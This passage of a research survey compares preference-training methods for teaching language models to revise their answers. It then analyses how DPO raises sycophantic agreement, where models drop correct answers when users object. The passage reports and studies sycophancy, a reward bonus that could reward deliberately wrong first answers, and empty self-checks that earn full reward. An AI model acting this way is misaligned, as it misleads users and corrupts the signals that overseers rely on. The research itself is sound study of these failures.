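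### How fair the comparison was

The right-hand column overstates what a DPO user would lose, because it compares SRPO's revisions with revisions from models that were not trained to revise. Some of SRPO's gain may come from those models making their answers worse when they revise. A DPO user could keep the first answer instead of revising it.

The summarisation prompts also put the baselines at a disadvantage. The revision prompt labelled the previous summary "example summary" and asked for a precise and concise summary of the post, but not for an improvement. SRPO had trained on this format and learned what to do with the example. A model without that training could reasonably treat the example as something to imitate, and in the samples Choi and colleagues print, DPO returns its draft unchanged. In the sample about caffeine supplements, SRPO's revision adds the product's name and monthly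 cost, which its draft had left out.

So DPO's flat line on the summarisation tasks is weak evidence that DPO models can't revise, because they may not have recognised this prompt as a request to revise.

Training length is another concern, because all three summarisation models trained for five epochs, and by then the DPO model may have been well past its peak, as in the earlier Reddit runs. SRPO's finite targets should make it less vulnerable to this. Choi and colleagues took DPO's settings from the original paper, although on Arena-Hard they tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate for every method.

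Revising also takes more computation. Five revisions mean generating six summaries instead of one, and the later ones need longer prompts. With the same amount of computation, a DPO model could write six independent summaries and a reward model could pick the best. The experiments don't include this comparison, so they don't show whether revising is a good use of the extra computation.

XSum also does not test the robustness theorem. The theorem concerns which responses the dataset compares for a given prompt, and moving from Reddit posts to news articles changes the prompts themselves. A test on a language model would keep the prompts fixed, build two datasets from different mixtures of responses, and check whether SRPO learned the same policy from both.

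The most useful missing baseline is ordinary DPO with drafts in the prompt, which would give the model the same revision practice as SRPO without the game or the squared loss. It might do well, since *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that a revision loss based on Bradley–Terry worked about as well as one derived as in SRPO. If that holds generally, most of SRPO's benefit comes from putting the draft in the context.

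### Revising the model's own drafts

SRPO trains the model to revise drafts from the dataset, but in use the model has to improve its own. Pásztor and colleagues avoid this mismatch by playing the game online. In their method, StackelbergGDA, the model writes a draft and a revision during training, and a preference model compares them. The prompt for the revision is "Improve the previous answer!" As in SRPO, one network writes both. The revising side learns at a higher rate so that it can keep up as the drafts change.

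They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small chat model, in this way and compared it with two methods that train only direct answers. RLOO uses reinforcement learning to maximise a reward, and Nash-MD-PG looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. All the models then received the same request to revise. The figures are average preference probabilities.

| Model | Its direct answer over Qwen's | Its revision of Qwen's answer over that answer | Its revision of its own answer over that answer |
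|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no further training | – | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| RLOO | 59.3% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 70.8% | 49.3% |
| StackelbergGDA | 73.4% | 80.3% | 60.6% |

RLOO improved the model's direct answers but made it worse at revising its own work. Its revisions lost to its drafts about 60% of the time. It beat Qwen's answer 59.3% of the time when it wrote from scratch, but only 53.4% when it read that answer first, so seeing the weaker draft seems to have made its answers worse. The untrained Qwen model gained slightly from revising its own answers (54.9%), but of the three models with further training, only StackelbergGDA gained from seeing a draft.

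Neither baseline is DPO, but as in DPO, their training doesn't include drafts. This time the prompt included a clear request for an improvement, so unclear instructions can't fully explain poor revision. The evidence is limited because the models are tiny and the scores come from the preference model rather than from people. Part of the gain may come from training for that kind of score.

In a larger run, Pásztor and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B model after SFT, using the Tülu 3 preference prompts and a 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 44.6% for revisions and 35.0% for direct answers, compared with 33.4% for the DPO version of the same model. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions, the DPO version scored highest at 75.2%, followed by direct answers at 71.7% and revisions at 61.9%.

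Training to revise didn't cause this drop. The SFT model's score already fell from 67.5% to 59.9% when it was asked to revise, and training raised both figures. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context caused the drop. The model may also follow a word limit in the first message less closely once the latest message asks for something better. A judge can prefer a revision that breaks an instruction the draft obeyed, so a win rate alone won't reveal the problem.

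### SRPO in Command A

The largest published use of SRPO is by Cohere, where it was developed. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere trained a 111-billion-parameter model for business use. For instruction following, Cohere tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO, found that SRPO did best across its evaluation tasks, and picked an SRPO checkpoint for "the final Instruct model".

That model is easy to confuse with Command A itself. It was an early stage, and a good deal of training followed:

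1. Starting from the Instruct model, Cohere fine-tuned six expert models, for areas such as code, safety and mathematics.
2. It merged the experts into one model by taking a weighted average of their parameters.
3. It trained six new experts from the merged model, with preference or reinforcement learning methods chosen for each area, and merged those too.
4. It polished the result, mainly to improve style and fix problems that merging had introduced.

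Cohere used SRPO again in the last stage. For each prompt, it took the response with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest reward as rejected. It averaged log probabilities over tokens to control for length, and alternated this offline training with online reinforcement learning until human ratings stopped improving. No comparison isolates SRPO's effect on the released model.

Cohere didn't use SRPO everywhere. It trained its safety expert with IPO, which performed about as well as DPO and better than SLiC, and its multilingual expert with DPO. Cohere, which invented SRPO, reports the comparison that favoured it in one sentence, without scores. The comparison is reasonable evidence that SRPO works at a much larger scale than 8 billion parameters. It is little evidence about revision, because a developer could prefer SRPO for its direct answers alone.

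## Direct and revised answers over repeated rounds of training

SRPO teaches a model to revise drafts from a fixed dataset. A model that can revise can also produce new training data, because a draft and a better revision form a preference pair. ARIES, whose revision loss was discussed earlier, repeats this over several rounds. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) renamed the method EVOLVE in the latest version of their paper, *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*. They score each model on both its direct answers and its revisions, which shows whether the two improve together.

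### The ARIES loop

The loop works only if the model can already revise a little, so the training puts drafts in the prompt from the start. An SFT term raises the probability of writing the better response after reading the prompt and a worse response. The preference loss then combines ordinary DPO on direct answers with a revision loss, whose weight is a constant $\alpha$. Writing $\Delta$ again for the change in log probability since the start of training, and $y_0$ for the draft, the Bradley–Terry form of the revision loss is

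$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w \mid x, y_0) - \Delta(y_l \mid x, y_0)\big]\Big).$$

This is the DPO loss with the draft added to the prompt.

Each round then has four steps:

1. The model answers every prompt.
2. It revises its answer three times, which makes four answers per prompt.
3. The software turns these into pairs. It either takes a late answer as chosen and an early one as rejected, or lets a reward model rank the answers.
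4. The model trains on the new pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

Treating later answers as chosen and earlier ones as rejected requires no extra labelling, but it assumes that revision usually helps. If it doesn't, many of the labels are wrong, and training makes the model worse at both direct answers and revisions. Using a reward model to choose between answers avoids this assumption but introduces the reward model's own biases.

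The DPO part of the loss also trains the model, as CLAIR does, to give the revised answer straight away. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use revision only for this purpose and don't train the model to revise. They ask a model to repair its own weak solutions to mathematics problems, keep a repaired solution only if a judge scores it higher than the original, and mostly pair repaired solutions with originals that used the same strategy. By contrast, *InSPO* (2025) argues that a model should see the alternative response during training because it can't otherwise learn to compare and contrast.

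### What two rounds changed

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the base model. The ARIES model went through two rounds with a reward model.

| Training | Measure | Direct | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.7 | 12.6 | −4.1 |
| Offline DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 17.9 | 18.3 | +0.4 |
| Offline DPO | Arena-Hard | 16.5 | 12.6 | −3.9 |
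| ARIES | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 45.0 | 62.3 | +17.3 |
| ARIES | Arena-Hard | 38.0 | 50.3 | +12.3 |
| ARIES | MATH | 48.7 | 50.1 | +1.4 |

When the DPO model revises its answers, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval hardly changes, though its raw win rate and its Arena-Hard score fall. Correcting for length adds 1.2 points to the direct answers and 5.7 points to the revisions, so the revisions were probably shorter and the judge marked them down for it. The drop on Arena-Hard may have the same cause. It is therefore safer to conclude that revision made no difference to the quality of the DPO model's answers than that it made them worse.

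The ARIES gains are harder to explain by length, because the 17-point rise was in the length-controlled win rate. The revised answers had a raw win rate of 63.3%, almost the same as the length-controlled rate.

The ARIES model's direct answers also beat the DPO model's by 27 points on that measure. This gain may have little to do with revision, because iterative DPO with a reward model can raise direct answers by a similar amount, and ARIES also uses fresh samples and a reward model. The difference between direct and revised answers from the same model is better evidence about revision, because everything else is equal.

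On MATH, the difference nearly disappears. Zeng and colleagues use mathematics to test transfer beyond the training domain, so even a small gain is some evidence of transfer. But the small size of the gain also suggests that much of what the model learned was how to make a chat response more appealing to a judge, which is easier than finding the error in a calculation.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that both the SFT and DPO terms contribute to the skill. The SFT term alone raised revised accuracy on MATH from 32.8% to 45.5%, so much of the gain came from imitating better answers with a draft in view. Removing the DPO term made both direct and revised answers worse. In SRPO, by contrast, training with the revision loss alone nearly matched the full method.

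The objection about SRPO's cost applies here too. A revised ARIES answer takes four generations, so the fair comparison is with the best of four independent answers, as picked by a reward model. Zeng and colleagues did compare revision with parallel sampling, but by average reward, and the average of four independent answers is no better than one answer. The best of four is another matter. If rewards follow a normal distribution, it lies about one standard deviation above the average. A revision that raised the average by half a standard deviation would therefore win the published comparison and lose to best-of-four. (Revision does have the advantage that nobody needs a reward model once training is over, though a developer who trained with one already has it.)

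### Can a model correct itself without outside information?

Zeng and colleagues report that language models show no clear sign that they can improve their own answers without being trained to. Huang, Chen and colleagues had already raised this doubt in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), which examined earlier results where models had seemed to correct themselves well. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds.

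Some of the earlier results had relied on the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a model that was already right never had the chance to spoil its answer. With this help, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Guessing could produce most of that gain, since a model that started at the same score and picked at random among the remaining options each time it learned it was wrong would reach 87.9% after two rounds.

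Without the help, accuracy fell. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonsenseQA, and GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

They also raised two objections that apply to ARIES. One again concerns the amount of computation used. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

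Some of the gain from revision in ARIES might come from the instruction to revise and not from the draft. On a task of writing text that includes a given list of words, an earlier paper had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its revision prompt contained a better explanation of the requirements than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the direct answers scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1. In *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, Ma, Tian and colleagues similarly found that in preference training, a fixed instruction to refine can improve the output even when there is no first answer to refine. Giving the trained ARIES model the instruction without a draft would show whether the instruction alone accounts for some of its gain.

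Models have changed since 2023, and the general claim in that paper's title no longer holds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, again without outside feedback. The table shows their accuracy before and after one revision on three kinds of question: SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula; the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which cover expert knowledge.

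| Model | SAT | BBEH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Every number went up, and the gains on SAT are large. SAT answers are also the easiest for a model to check, since it only has to substitute the values into the formula. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the SAT problems. On BBEH, revision tended to help more on subtasks that two LLM judges rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Revision made little difference or worsened results on subtasks that were neither easy to verify nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film.

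The HLE column looks less impressive when the right answers lost in revision are separated from those gained. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11% of the questions correctly at first, and revision lost 8.5 of those 11 points. Its accuracy still rose because it gained 11 points on questions it had first got wrong. Since it abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, it wasn't finding errors in any ordinary sense. At accuracies this low, many of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, which the model would be unlikely to reproduce when revising.

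In one case, the word game Codenames, revision lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score, and the model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with sampling more answers, so the objection that the extra compute could be used for sampling still stands. But their results show that whether revision helps depends on the task, and that checking a draft well matters more than being able to rewrite it.

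### Why stored corrections teach so little

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found that fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections hardly worked. This had seemed a natural remedy if models revise badly because they seldom practise. They then developed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning instead. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of all 500 MATH test problems whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

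| Training | First answer | Second answer | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on wrong answers matched with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
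| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training only on successful corrections made the model turn even more right answers wrong, presumably because every draft in the data was wrong and the model learned to change drafts. Adding examples of right answers that stay right prevented most of these errors, but also made the model less likely to change any answer. In the fifth row, it never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right.

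Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is a mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model makes after training. As they fine-tuned a model, its corrections improved on a fixed set of drafts written by the original model but got worse on drafts it wrote itself. They found a similar pattern in programming. Fine-tuning on stored corrections raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

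The other cause is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn full marks by improving its answer on the second attempt, or by writing the best possible first answer and then repeating it. The data doesn't favour the first strategy, and the second is easier to learn. Training on the model's own drafts doesn't fix this. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on two-attempt conversations, both attempts improved, but the second didn't improve more than the first, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

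Offline pairs with a draft in the prompt have the same problem. The analysis of SRPO showed that a model can satisfy the revision loss by favouring the chosen response equally in every context, regardless of the draft.

SCoRe deals with the mismatch by having the model write both attempts during training, and with the collapse by splitting training into two stages:

1. **Separate the attempts.** The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't improve the first answer, so it has to learn to improve the second.
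2. **Train both together.** Both answers now earn a reward of 1 if they are correct. The second also earns a bonus of $\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards and $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1.

With $\alpha$ at 2, two right answers earn a total of 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1, and two wrong answers earn 0. A model could therefore increase its total by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. There is no sign of this on MATH, where first answers were right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus. On the programming test HumanEval, SCoRe's first answers were slightly less accurate than the original model's (52.4% against 53.7%), a difference of only two of the 164 problems.

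SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points between the first and second answers to a gain of 4.4. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The model changed about 2% of its correct first answers to wrong ones, down from 30%, and corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%. Its second answers would still have been right about 62.5% of the time if it had corrected errors only as often as the original model did, but only about 48% of the time if it had spoiled correct answers as often as the original.

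The wording of the prompt also contributed to the original model's drop in score. It said there might be an error in the model's solution "because of lack of understanding of the question". A model that treats this suggestion as evidence of an error will change correct answers. The original model lost only one point with the prompts from Self-Refine, an older method that involves no training.

Still, the 4.4-point gain reflects 29 corrected problems and 7 spoiled ones, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The gain on HumanEval was larger, from 52.4% to 64.6%. Training on direct answers alone gave the best first answers on MATH (61.8%), but revision lowered accuracy to 59.4%. Revision also lowered the accuracy of the small Qwen model trained with RLOO on direct answers alone.

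Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with independent sampling at an equal budget, a comparison missing for ARIES. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions scored 7.4 points higher than a single solution. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting scored 10.5 points higher. Revision can therefore be a better use of the budget than more independent solutions, at least for a model trained to revise and on problems where a vote makes sense. SCoRe trained for only one round of revision and needs a checker during training, so its results are weak evidence on whether a third or fourth revision of a chat response is worthwhile.

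The failure of stored corrections counts against ARIES less than it might seem. ARIES collects new drafts from the current model in every round, which should limit the mismatch, and its large gains on chat show that the model didn't simply repeat its first answer there. On MATH, though, its gain of 1.4 points is close to the 1.8 points that Gemini gained from fine-tuning on stored corrections. The two models and their training data differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither result suggests that the model had learned to find mathematical errors.

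### Checking within a single response

So far, the draft and the revision have been separate messages. A reasoning model can instead write both in one response, with a check in between. Suppose the response consists of a draft $y_1$, a check $v$ and a corrected answer $y_2$. Its log probability is then

$$\log\pi(y_1, v, y_2 \mid x) = \log\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \log\pi(v \mid x, y_1) + \log\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1, v).$$

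The last two terms are the probabilities of checking the draft and of correcting it, so DPO on whole responses of this kind trains revision directly, even though the prompt is only a question.

In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model. GPT-4o first produced traces that solve a problem, verify the solution and, if it is wrong, correct it up to four times. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples taught the model this format. In the last stage, semi-online DPO, the model wrote several traces for each problem, and a stronger model picked the better and worse ones based on the final answer, the coherence of the reasoning and the quality of the checks. Qian and colleagues report that refreshing the pairs this way worked better than fully offline DPO.

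| Stage | Correct verdicts on its own steps | Errors detected | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.9% | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 57.9 |
| After SFT | 56.1% | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 59.8 |
| After semi-online DPO | 69.2% | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% | 62.5 |

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's traces made the model correct more errors, but it also made the model change more than four times as many right answers to wrong ones as before. DPO on the model's own traces increased the corrections further and cut the number of spoiled answers nearly in half, though that number stayed above its original level. This roughly fits Kumar and colleagues' diagnosis, since the model first learned to correct from traces containing errors it had not made itself, and became more selective after training on its own traces.

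The cause of the rise in benchmark scores is less clear. The DPO stage used about 20,000 further examples and the judgements of a stronger model, both of which could improve the trained model's first answers. A comparison with DPO on solutions without checks would show how much the checking adds.

Training on whole traces also has a drawback that separate messages avoid. If the chosen trace begins with 16:05 and later corrects it to 16:15, DPO makes both the wrong start and the correction more likely, unless the rejected trace begins the same way and the effects on that start cancel. Qian and colleagues define a mask that marks the steps for checking and correcting, which could keep a model from imitating the mistakes, but their DPO loss doesn't use it.

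When the model verified an answer by solving the problem again, it tended to confirm what it had already written. When it instead assumed the answer was wrong and looked for a contradiction, its verdicts were more balanced but less accurate overall. *ReVISE* trains verification and correction separately, in that order, using preference pairs built from failed and successful reasoning paths.

A similar ambiguity to the one behind behaviour collapse affects reasoning models. A reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to perfect its first draft, since a trace that starts wrong but recovers earns the same reward as one that was right all along. The reward is also the same if the trace that was right all along then adds an empty check, so text that looks like checking is weak evidence of checking. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) noted that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 revise their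 reasoning as they go, but that nobody had systematically measured how much this improves their answers.

Asking a model to revise helps less if it has already checked its work before replying. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the strongest model in their tests gained least. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points.

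## Whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects

Users who doubt an answer often object without giving a reason. In the train example, the model correctly answers 16:15, the user replies "That's wrong", and the model switches to 16:05. Researchers call it sycophantic agreement when a model drops a correct answer because the user says it is wrong. DPO can more than double how often this happens, even though preference datasets contain hardly any conversations like this.

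### A test on questions the models get right

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence. The researchers gave the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU test set to 49 models and training checkpoints, then used 1,000 of the 1,032 that all 49 answered correctly. After the model's first answer, the user sends one of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of second answers that are wrong, averaged over the objections.

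OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the chat model in the Olmo 3 family, had a rate of 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after later reinforcement learning. How often the model gave in depended heavily on the wording of the objection. After DPO, it gave in to one of the 11 objections 92% of the time and never gave in to another.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The model gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The rise was therefore limited to bare objections. When the user named a wrong option, the model already gave in almost every time after SFT, so DPO could hardly raise the rate.

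### Changing who writes the pairs

About half of this model's preference pairs are delta learning pairs, again with Qwen3-32B's responses chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. On the same test, Qwen3-32B drops 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B drops 0.6%. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on different parts of the data.

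| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on delta learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |

The figure for the delta learning pairs is 35% in the main text and 38.1% in the full results. Reversing the labels leaves the prompts and responses unchanged, so the rise must come from which model's responses training favours. Reversal isn't a usable remedy, though, because it also cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%.

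They then trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of generators, always from the same model family. $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses.

This correlation depends heavily on one generator, Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces extreme ratios in the six pairings that include it. Without those pairings, the published figures give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2. Some individual results don't fit the correlation either. Qwen3-14B has a slightly lower rate than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its responses to Qwen3-4B's raised the student's rate to 24.5%, and the opposite preference lowered it to 6.6%. Perhaps students also learn something that correlates with model size. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smaller OLMo 2 model is the more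 deferential one, and preferring its responses gave a rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for preferring the larger model's.

Judged pairs don't always raise the rate. Tülu 3 8B used only judged pairs, and its rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. A large pool of generators probably helps because no single deferential model supplies all the chosen responses. But a large pool doesn't always prevent an increase, since Olmo 3's judged pairs still raised the rate by almost nine points.

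### How a difference between generators transfers

The implicit reward explains why a preference pair can carry more than its label was meant to record. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Someone sees two responses, $y$ and $y'$, in random order and has to guess which is the chosen one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is $y$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} - \log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right),$$

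where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two generators assign. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The policy that fits the labels best is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Anything C does more often than R earns a positive reward. If training taught the OLMo model the whole difference between the Qwen models and $\beta$ were 1, its odds of dropping a correct answer would rise by a factor of 26, taking its rate from 12.5% to 79%. The actual rate was much lower, but still nearly three times Qwen3-32B's own. Imitating Qwen3-32B wouldn't produce a rate that high. The experiment with bold headings overshot in the same way.

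This argument is incomplete because the formula applies only to prompts in the dataset, and those contain almost no objections. The loss doesn't determine how the model responds to objections, so the trait has to spread through the shared weights. Training that makes ordinary responses more like Qwen3-32B's and less like Qwen3-0.6B's evidently also makes responses to objections more like Qwen3-32B's, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism.

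Objections that name a wrong option provide a rough check of the theory. Qwen3-32B gives in to them 54.0% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 59.1%, so the theory predicts little change, or a slight fall. In the retrained Tülu model, the rate on these objections fell from 71.4% to 59.7%, while the rate on bare objections more than doubled. The fall matches the predicted direction, but training on the original judged pairs also lowered the rate, to 61.2%.

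If the contrast matters more than the chosen responses themselves, other losses that use both kinds of response should have a similar effect. Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo model with six of them on the full dataset. (APO comes in two versions.)

| Training | Sycophantic agreement rate | Second answers with no readable choice |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
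| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's rise. The figures for IPO and especially APO-Down are uncertain because many of their second answers couldn't be scored. The results for the other four losses are still enough to show that the problem isn't specific to DPO.

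### Why reading the data doesn't reveal it

A developer who inspected Olmo 3's preference pairs would find nothing wrong. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain more than one turn. Blank and colleagues searched those multi-turn pairs for users correcting the model and found 11 that involved a factual correction. None of the 11 showed a model dropping a correct answer. In each, both responses did what the user asked, and the chosen one was better.

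The researchers also tried to identify the harmful pairs using the model's hidden vectors. They measured how DPO had changed these vectors on the test questions, then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed most in the direction of that change. In an earlier study of a different behaviour, removing the top 30,000 pairs by this method had eliminated 63% of the problem. Here, removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect.

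A third method scores each pair by how much a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure shifts the model towards the chosen response over the rejected one. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta learning pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

These results suggest that pairs throughout the dataset each contribute a little to the signal. The rate grew with the number of randomly selected delta learning pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A filter that leaves 200,000 pairs in place is therefore unlikely to work.

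Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found much the same. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the responses as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected responses than chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by an improved detector lowered the rate of sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount.

### Labellers who reward agreement

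The older explanation of sycophancy is that people like to be agreed with, so they favour agreeable responses when labelling. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data by 23 features and used a regression to find which predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, labellers preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also preferred truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict when the user is mistaken.

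Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such labels make a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt with a false belief, and let $y_1$ be a response that agrees and $y_0$ one that corrects the user. Pairs of two agreeing or two correcting responses say nothing about which kind is better, so the relevant quantity is the average log odds over mixed pairs:

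$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training moves the policy only slightly, training increases agreement exactly when $B$ is positive. $B$ can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining 10%, where the agreement is absurd. They then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.1, so training reduces agreement.

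Researchers used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, to see how often rewards favour agreement. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found similarly mixed results in three human preference datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

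Labeller bias can't easily explain the rise in OLMo. The delta learning pairs had no labeller, because a fixed rule marked Qwen3-32B's response as chosen. Blank and colleagues also had a language model score agreement throughout the dataset. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. If the labeller explanation were right, these pairs should have made the model less sycophantic.

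Both explanations could apply to a dataset in which people compare responses from very different models. One way to separate them is to have the same responses relabelled by a judge known to ignore whether a response agrees with the user. If labeller bias is the cause, the rise should disappear. Changing the models that generate the responses while keeping the same labellers would test the other explanation.

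### Deference or general readiness to revise?

A test that starts from correct answers counts every change as a mistake. A model that had become more willing to reconsider all its answers, including wrong ones, would score worse even if it served users better. Qwen3-0.6B has a near-perfect score because it hardly ever drops an answer after a bare objection, but it adopts a wrong option 59% of the time when the user names one, so its score is weak evidence of good judgement.

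A user's objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, even if the user gives no reason. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. If the model is right 99% of the time and users object at the same rates, the chance is 94%. The OLMo test uses easy questions, where keeping the answer is clearly correct, so its results may not carry over to questions that the model often gets wrong.

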